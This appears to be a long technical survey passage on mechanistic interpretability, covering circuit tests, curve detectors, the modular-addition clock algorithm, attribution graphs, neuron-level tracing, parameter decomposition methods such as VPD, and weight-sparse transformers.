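Even a one-layer model has far more useful connections than anyone could read, so researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. For example, they might look for the small part of a language model that makes a verb agree with its subject. They call such a part a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them in the original network.

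### Testing a circuit

Any set of neurons can be called a circuit, so researchers test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. To test sufficiency, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. They often set the ablated units to their average activation over a dataset instead of to zero, because later layers may never receive zero in normal use. To test necessity, they ablate only the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears.

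Both tests need a number for the behaviour. For verb agreement after "The parents", this can be the output score for "are" minus the score for "is". Call it m. Then

share kept = (m after the ablation − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose m is 5 in the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit keeps 90% of the behaviour, and if m is 1.4 with the circuit removed, the rest of the model keeps 10%. For a perfect circuit, these figures would be 100% and 0%.

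A circuit can pass the test for sufficiency and fail the test for necessity. For example, a network could contain both pairs of neurons from the first section, h1 and h2 as well as g1 and g2. It would compute "exactly one" with each pair, add half of each result, and answer yes if the total is above 0.25. With either pair set to zero, the network would still answer correctly on all four inputs, so each pair is sufficient but neither is necessary.

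Sufficiency and necessity only look at the output. Faithfulness asks for more, namely that the explanation matches what the network really computes on the way there. One way to test it is to change something inside the network and see whether the explanation predicts the result. If h2 really subtracts 2 from the output, then forcing h2 to 1 when a single input is on should lower the output from 1 to −1. (The word causes confusion, because many papers use "faithfulness" for the sufficiency score.)

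### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the best-known circuit in an image classifier. Ten neurons in an early layer respond to curved lines, each preferring a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Most of their input comes from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

In an image network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the picture. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5-by-5 grid between an earlier curve detector and a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, with zeros and small negative weights around them. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Between detectors with opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The same pattern, rotated, appears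 for the other curve detectors in the family, so one explanation covers all ten.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested this explanation by rebuilding the circuit with a short program, which set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying the original weights. Edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the rebuilt neurons respond approximately as the original ones do.

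This is unusually good evidence, since a vague or mistaken explanation would hardly have produced working neurons. But the copy has only about 50,000 weights and doesn't handle colours and textures as well as the original. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, which may be part of the reason the copy is less robust. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found that at least some neurons that had looked uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

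Real photographs are also less clear-cut than drawn curves. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten neurons. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of its total activation. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that he had missed, and others may be noise that activates the neuron. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody would guess from the description "detects curves".

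### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation of this kind is of a much smaller network with an artificial task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the correct output is 37. The model has 512 MLP neurons and four attention heads. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

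Picture 113 positions evenly spaced round a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding b means moving b positions further round, and going past the top takes care of the remainder. The network does this with cosines and sines. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. Then:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into its starting vector, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
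2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The output weights give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which they get by multiplying the cosine and sine from step 2 by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adding the results.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with a single value of k the best wrong answer scores almost as high, at cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each value arranges the numbers differently round the circle, so a wrong answer that is near the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

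Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and here each value of k is one frequency. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are noticeably present in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the model make significant use of five. Multiplying out the weights between the 512 neurons and the 113 output scores gives a table of 57,856 numbers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce that table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

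The table shows how the network uses the neurons' activations. Those activations also closely match the prediction, with the cosine or sine of the sum accounting for 93–98% of their variation along each of the ten directions. Finally, ablating the five key frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

In another check, Nanda and colleagues replaced the model's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the loss on new pairs fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. So what the formula leaves out is mostly noise, at least for this task. The formula covers every possible input and matches the weights, which makes it about as close to a full weight-level explanation as anyone has come for a trained transformer. It isn't quite exact, because although most neurons fit a simple formula with a single frequency, some don't.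 It also explains how this network does addition, not how every network does, because other training settings can produce different mechanisms, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

### What made these two readable

The curve circuit repeats one pattern in ten rotations, and the addition circuit repeats one formula at five frequencies, so a short explanation can cover tens of thousands of weights. Both circuits are also easier to trace because they involve few layers. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, and the adding transformer has a single layer. Researchers could also test any input they wanted, by drawing curves or by running all 12,769 sums.

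They also knew what to look for, because mathematicians have long used waves to describe this kind of addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows what can happen without that knowledge. It studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The weights seem to use every frequency at once when analysed with the Fourier transform that had worked for addition, and earlier work had suggested that the network used a different, less interpretable algorithm.

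A transform made for multiplication removes the mess without changing the weights. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number, modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. (Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.) With the numbers arranged by exponent, the embedding uses few frequencies, the neurons fall into clean groups, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Nobody knows a transform that would do this for grammar or general knowledge, so researchers have to find the units in a language model some other way.

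### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how a language model arrives at one output token for one prompt. It studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active per token on average. The imitation isn't perfect, so for each prompt they add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.

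Then they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on this prompt, together with the factors that rescale the stream. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

edge from s to t = as · wst

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input sum. The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. They then group similar features by hand.

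For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Haiku shows two paths and looks nothing like the clock algorithm. One path handles the last digits, with a feature for "6 plus 9" leading to one for sums that end in 5. The other estimates that the sum is near 92. Together they favour 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was that of 9 plus 9. This fits the two-path explanation, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

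The error nodes show how much of the computation is missing from the graph. All the influence on the output starts either at the tokens of the prompt or at an error node. In one example graph with 10 million features, 61% started at tokens and 39% at error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 80% for the same graph. Pruning lowers this score, as in these versions of a graph for a different prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym.

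| Nodes kept | Lenient score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

These scores are for single examples, and some prompts do much worse. In a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. This is a problem for safety work, which often involves strange prompts. A harder test runs the transcoder without error correction. In this test, the transcoder for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the model half the time, on prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence.

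Graphs that freeze attention don't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to, and the scores don't measure this omission. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not how an attention head found that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the B in the list but not to the reason for choosing it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

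The graphs may also be wrong about the parts they do include, because they describe the transcoder and not the original MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the original model and the version with the transcoder, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but became less similar over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a mechanism, but each hypothesis needs its own experiment on the original model.

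### From one prompt to the weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt because the activations and the part of each connection that runs through attention change with the prompt. The virtual weight between two features stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to build a general map from these virtual weights, but interference weights made this difficult. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game had no clear relation to games.

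They tried to filter these out by multiplying each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the two features are together:

adjusted weight = V · average(as·at) / average(at)

The list for the game feature became much more sensible. But some tiny virtual weights also rose to the top, so the ranking depends heavily on the sample of text and less on the weights. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero however important the connection is.

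The general map did work for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. As with the one-layer transformer, it helped that they could run every possible input. Most areas of language have no such list of inputs, and they mostly found the general connections hard to understand.

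### Tracing circuits through neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of computation to train, and it produces the error nodes. Arora and colleagues asked whether the model's own neurons could be used instead.

They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and a standard set of agreement tests. The sentences come in pairs that differ in number, such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). Harder versions put other words in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, 300 pairs served to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. Each neuron gets a score:

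score = (activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × slope of m

The slope measures how much m would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Arora and colleagues hold attention, rescaling and the neurons' gates fixed and calculate the slope in a single backward pass through the model. They keep the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and run the original model to see how much of the behaviour remains.

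The full circuit includes more than the 100 or so neurons that control agreement. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders over neurons. Arora and colleagues' method closes that gap, which they attribute to two choices in the earlier studies. Those studies used the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, and this made circuits about 100 times larger than using the neurons' own activations. They also estimated the slopes with a noisier method.

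Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison tested neurons only with an activation cut-off, not with gradient-based tracing. The two groups' results are compatible, though, because Ameisen's is mostly about how easy the units are to interpret and Arora's about how many units a circuit needs.

The explanation is longer than a count of two hundred neurons suggests, because it also includes the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep a little over 80% of the behaviour. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Because the circuit's nodes are MLP neurons, it also doesn't identify the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb.

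*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement in a smaller model, Pythia-1B. The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. The head, in layer 13, carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. Some neurons there support the correct verb form, while others seem to oppose it. The circuit is nearly as necessary and sufficient as the set of components the search started with, which had about 6,000 times as many neurons.

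Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had found similar groups of transcoder features in a different model. Steering five of the six groups changed the answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. Steering the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, didn't change the top answer.

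Changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Neuron descriptions are much more useful here because the circuit shows which of them matter for the question. But the circuit is a selection of 23 neurons out of 257, made by people who knew what answer they hoped to see.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exactly one", the same function as the two-neuron network. They found many circuits inside it that gave the right output on every input, and many ways to interpret the neurons of any one circuit as logic gates.

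They also tried the opposite approach, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a candidate, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the matching change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

Some of this ambiguity comes from testing sufficiency alone. In the network with both the h pair and the g pair, each pair gives the right answers without the other, so a search for sufficient circuits finds two that work in different ways. Testing necessity as well rules out both and points to the correct account, that the network uses all four neurons. But the missing necessity test can't explain all of the ambiguity, because Méloux and colleagues intervened on the network's internals and still didn't single out one algorithm.

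One response they discuss is to drop the demand for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Others are to tighten the criteria or to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many possible circuits implement the same algorithm, so a difference in circuits does not necessarily mean a difference in algorithm.

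"Exactly one" also has only four inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. The clock algorithm had to fit the embedding, the neurons and the output weights, and give the right scores on 12,769 inputs. Another explanation that met all these tests would have to be very similar. Circuits in language models are supported by much less evidence, usually a few hundred similar sentences. Two circuits that agree on those sentences could easily disagree on the unusual prompt that an auditor cares about.

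*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that one popular method for language models gives markedly different circuits when the prompts are paraphrased. The choice of method and of the smallest unit also matters, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024). Repeating the search with reworded prompts is an easy check, and a circuit that changes a lot shouldn't be taken for the mechanism.

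### Looking for the smallest circuit

It is hard to settle such disputes by choosing the smallest circuit that works, because there are too many candidates to check. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that finding minimal circuits is computationally hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network.

The result is about the worst case, which may be a network that looks nothing like the ones training produces. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier. The result also concerns the exact minimum, but someone who wants to understand verb agreement would be happy with 25 neurons where 18 would do. Practical methods avoid the full search by scoring each part separately, as Arora and colleagues do, or by fitting a statistical model to the activations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting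 Large Language Models* (2026) uses the statistical approach, and its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the language model.

These methods are fast because they don't guarantee finding the best circuit. The 18-neuron circuit in Pythia came from removing neurons one after another as long as little changed, and according to the study, a smaller or better circuit may exist. The published size of a circuit is therefore an upper limit on how many neurons the behaviour needs. Such a circuit can show that a few neurons are enough, but it can't show that a neuron outside it plays no part.

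### What the word covers

Researchers don't fully agree on what a circuit is. For Olah and colleagues, its connections are the weights of the original network, so the circuit is the same for every input. Arora and colleagues let both the units and the connections depend on the input, and they count one neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes. Ameisen and colleagues draw their graphs in a substitute model with frozen attention. Méloux and colleagues accept any part of the network that contains a path from input to output, and rely on tests to identify the good ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that networks can also be explained without circuits. In the 1990s, researchers described small recurrent networks, which read a sentence one symbol at a time, as machines that move between a few states.

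The loose use of "circuit" makes sizes hard to compare. The 18 neurons in Pythia, the 200 in Llama and the 55 nodes of a pruned attribution graph are counts of different things in different models, and each explanation leaves out a different amount of the behaviour. The loose use also obscures how widely each explanation applies. The curve circuit can be used to predict how the network will respond to a new picture, while an attribution graph has to be rebuilt for each prompt.

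## Methods that work on the weights themselves

Circuit tracing starts from one behaviour and looks for the units that produce it. Some researchers start from the weights instead. They divide a trained network's weights into parts before choosing any behaviour to explain, or they train networks with very few connections. An explanation built from the weights could in principle cover every input.

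### Dividing a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition ("parameter" is another word for weight) treats a network's weights as a sum of simpler sets of weights. In its current form, it writes every weight matrix W as a sum of pieces, each the product of two vectors:

W = u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + … + uC·vCᵀ

Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, it computes the number v·x, which measures how far x points along v, and multiplies u by that number. The output therefore depends only on the part of x along v and is always a multiple of u.

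You can divide any matrix in endlessly many ways, and most of them are useless. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a division with four properties:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
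- Each piece is as simple as possible.

For example, the "at least one" network from the first section has output weights of 1 for h1 and −1 for h2, so its output matrix is the single row (1, −1). The table compares three ways of dividing that row into pieces. A piece matters on an input if removing it would change the output.

| Pieces | Number that matter with one input on | Number that matter with both on |
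|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), undivided | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −2) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Giving each neuron its own piece is the worst of these divisions, because both pieces matter when both inputs are on. In the last row of the table, the piece (1, −2) computes h1 − 2·h2, which is "exactly one", and the piece (0, 1) computes "both". For any input, at least one of these pieces outputs exactly zero, so removing or halving it doesn't change the result. This division splits "at least one" into "exactly one" and "both", which is correct, though few people would describe it that way.

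Leaving the row undivided works equally well by this measure, so the method needs its fourth property. Without it, the method could leave the whole network as a single piece.

A matrix can also have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which matters for superposition. In the triangle network, a matrix with two columns recovers three features from two dimensions, and it divides into three pieces, one per feature. When only the first feature is on, ReLU sets the other two pieces' outputs to zero, so any amount of those pieces can be removed without changing the result.

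### From APD to VPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first version of the method, appeared in early 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. The user had to guess in advance how many components each input needed. APD also used slopes to estimate which components matter, and these estimates are often inaccurate.

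Their replacement, SPD, uses rank-one pieces, which are far smaller. A piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes only 3,840 numbers. SPD also trains a helper network to predict each piece's importance g on each input, from 0 (one can remove it freely) to 1 (the network needs all of it). During training, SPD multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. The pieces and the helper are trained together to keep the output the same as the original network's, with a penalty on high importances. If the helper rates a necessary piece too low, random removal damages the output. If it rates a useless piece too high, it pays the penalty for nothing.

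SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two that had been too hard for APD. On language models, though, random removals were too weak a test. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each move an output score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random amount of each piece typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but removing all the pieces that push it down raises it by 50. Bushnaq's team found that decompositions trained only on random removals could do worse than random guessing when a search chose what to remove.

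Their 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging removals and trains the pieces to limit the damage. Its loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals that the search finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals |
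| Importance minimality | High importances, through the sum of g^p over all pieces |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that matter on many tokens |
| Delta-L2 | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is small, the penalty for an importance of 0.1 is nearly half the penalty for an importance of 1, which pushes the helper to set small importances to zero.

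The frequency term favours simple pieces. A piece that matters on f tokens gets a penalty of roughly f·log2(1 + f), which grows slightly faster than f. On the four inputs of the "at least one" network, the undivided row matters three times, so its penalty is 3·log2 4, or 6. The pieces (1, −2) and (0, 1) matter twice and once, and their penalties add up to about 4.2. Dividing the row therefore lowers the frequency term, while the importance term stays the same.

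The third requirement, that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, rules out a kind of lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. Someone could invent a separate piece for every passage in the dataset, each built to give the right output for that passage by itself. Only one piece would matter per passage, and the outputs would be perfect, but the pieces would have nothing to do with how the network works. The lookup table fails the requirement because leaving some of the other passages' pieces switched on would ruin the output.

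The same requirement can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, idle circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An unrestricted search could keep the noise that pushes one way and remove the rest, as in the example with 10,000 pieces, and a good decomposition would fail. When testing a decomposition, the team therefore makes the search use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find recurring faults and can't exploit an accident of one sentence.

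### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the table that turns tokens into vectors and back, which holds more than half of the model's weights.

VPD could have used up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these matter for any one token. Even if all 205 were of the largest kind, together they would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights VPD decomposed.

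The next table gives the loss with different pieces left on. The last column gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

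With only the 205 important pieces on, the model's loss rises by 0.23, which means it gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability on (geometric) average. It then predicts text about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through training. A rise of this size corresponds to such an early point because most of a training run goes into small late improvements. The 205 pieces therefore seem to capture the broad outlines of the computation but miss much of the fine detail.

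Transcoders are the obvious alternative to VPD. The team compared the methods by replacing all four MLP layers at once, with equal numbers of active units, counted in three different ways. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained the usual way. This comparison favours VPD, because it trains on the model's final output while ordinary transcoders train one layer at a time. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead, and the best of these transcoders raised the loss by little more than half as much as VPD did.

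Some of those transcoders had trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Each kind did well under the conditions it had trained in but raised the loss 3 to 20 times as much under the other conditions. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original MLP layers never had to do. VPD's results hardly changed between the two conditions. Some transcoders are the better substitute for predicting text, but VPD looks more like a description of the original model.

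### Do the pieces belong to the network?

Larger transcoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends partly on how many the researcher asks for. VPD is less sensitive to this choice, since quadrupling its capacity didn't increase the number of components it used.

A second comparison between transcoders and VPD is weaker than it looks. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match in a larger transcoder, while only 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD run had more than one match in a large run. But two vectors counted as a match only if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, and even VPD runs of the same size rarely agree that well. When the team repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the most similar output vectors had an average similarity of only 0.48, and the average for whole pieces was 0.28.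 Since VPD pieces rarely have even one match, few will have more than one.

Low agreement between runs is also a problem in itself, because if VPD were finding the network's own parts, one would expect it to find roughly the same parts each time. Transcoders with the usual training scored 0.81 on the same test. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much the low agreement should count, since a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a statement such as "this piece handles emoticons" would describe only one way of dividing the network, and another run could divide it differently.

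### Attention across several heads

A list of neurons leaves out the attention layers, and attribution graphs usually hold attention fixed. Parameter decomposition can handle attention like the rest of the network, because attention heads have weight matrices too.

To decide how much token i attends to token j, a head turns i's vector into a "query" and j's vector into a "key" and compares them. If Q and K are the weight matrices that produce the query and the key, the score (leaving out scaling and an adjustment for distance) is

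sij = (Q·xi)·(K·xj)

Writing Q and K as sums of pieces turns the score into a sum over pairs, with c standing for a query piece and k for a key piece:

sij = Σ (vc·xi) · (uc·uk) · (vk·xj)

The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds to token i, and the last is how strongly the key piece responds to token j. The middle factor depends only on the weights and determines how much attention the pair produces. The model's second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to go through by hand.

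One pair of query and key pieces makes tokens attend to whatever came just before them. Its query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and its key piece on 99.8%. The pair has this effect in several of the layer's heads, including one that puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Researchers usually credit this behaviour to a single "previous token head". Removing the pair's query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece made little difference.

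Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It pairs with one key piece for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", but not "he is". The detector is rather crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not establish what later layers do with the information, so this explains how the model selects which words to attend to, but not yet why attending to them helps.

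### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team found that six pieces of the model were enough to produce this prediction. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

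The six-piece circuit is a doubtful explanation because it is much more confident than the network it came from. It is so confident because the parts of the network that favour other words are switched off. When an adversarial search could choose how much of the other pieces to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, so those pieces do affect the prediction.

The team then repeated the search and required the answer to survive adversarial removals. The search kept 150 pieces, and the probability under the worst removals was 0.443. The team traced only the strongest paths through those pieces, and these were nearly the same as the two paths in the small circuit. The small circuit therefore captures the main route but leaves out many other pieces that are involved.

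The team expects the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by switching parts off without searching for the worst case, as they do in much of the published work. The adversarial test may be too strict, since it can exploit noise, so some of the 150 pieces may not be needed. But the count drops from 150 to six when the test is relaxed, which is a good reason to check how any small circuit behaves when the rest of the network is only partly off.

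### Editing the model by hand

An engineer who understands a mechanism should be able to change it. The team tested this by trying to make the model complete all emoticons, such as ":)" and ";)", as the surprised face ": o", without changing how it handles colons and semicolons elsewhere.

Researchers found a piece in the third layer that matters almost only on the first character of an emoticon. They kept what it reads and replaced what it writes with the direction for the token "o". This edit made the model predict surprised faces without any further training.

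For comparison, the team trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, to do the same job. Adapters trained on ten examples damaged the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but damaged text in general more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. The team says it picked this task because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons.

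The edit is still good evidence about that one piece. Changing what the piece writes had the effect its description predicted, and someone who knew only when the piece was active couldn't have planned the change. As an engineering method, this kind of edit would be most useful when there are no labelled examples to train on.

### What VPD leaves unexplained

Bushnaq and colleagues say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like, though they don't know how robust a good decomposition should be. The KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives 67.2, so removing pieces that VPD classifies as unimportant can do more than half as much harm as removing everything.

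A second gap is that VPD identifies the pieces and some of the connections between them, but not yet the algorithm they carry out. The team can measure how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but these measurements aren't enough to calculate the model's output. That would also require knowing how pieces combine inside the MLP neurons, where the non-linear function makes the effect of one piece depend on the others. Early results suggest that these interactions are simpler than they might have been.

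The team also has no general measure of how simple a piece is, and uses rank and frequency as proxies. Its method for grouping pieces from different matrices only compares pieces that matter on the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that work across several tokens.

By the dimensions in the paper, the helper network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has explained how it selects the pieces that matter. One can check its selections by removing pieces, but without it a reader with all 10,000 pieces wouldn't know which 205 to look at. Decomposing the model took about a quarter as many tokens as training it, but probably more computation, because the much larger helper ran alongside. A similar ratio would make the method impractical for the largest models.

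Other ways of dividing up weights are still appearing, such as Sparse Weight Decomposition in August 2026.

### Training a network with few connections

The other approach is to train models whose weights are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

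In a model whose neurons each have only a few connections, a neuron can't take part in many unrelated computations. To find the circuit for a task in such a model, Gao and colleagues removed as many units as they could while the model still did the task, setting the removed units to their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary models with a similar loss, and they passed tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the task.

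In one task, the model has to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. You could write the circuit as a short program, and it is much closer to a weight-level explanation than an attribution graph is. The first author, leogao (2025), emphasises in a summary of the work that the circuits don't depend on a particular input.

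For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3 has at least tens of thousands of times as many weights. A sparse model may also solve a problem differently from the dense models that people use, so understanding the sparse model doesn't necessarily explain the dense ones.

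In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The tasks included choosing between "him" and "her", and deciding whether a sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark. Pruning again produced small circuits that were easy to read, but Drori found evidence that they didn't match what the full model computes.

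The loss for the question-mark task compares only the scores of the full stop and the question mark, so a pruned model could rate "the" far above both and still get a perfect result. Pruning also selects for any small set of units that does the task, whether or not the full model does it that way. Drori got smaller circuits by setting removed units to zero than by setting them to their averages, so a circuit's size depends partly on what replaces the removed units.

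The six-piece circuit for "her" had the same flaw. A circuit with few connections is easier to read, but pruning may still have found the wrong one. Testing the 12-unit quotation circuit adversarially, as was done for VPD, would be a good check.

### Describing when a single weight matters

Sparse models also make it feasible to study weights one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask of a single non-zero weight on which inputs it matters. Their procedure resembles automated neuron description:

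1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every position in a body of text.
2. Take the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
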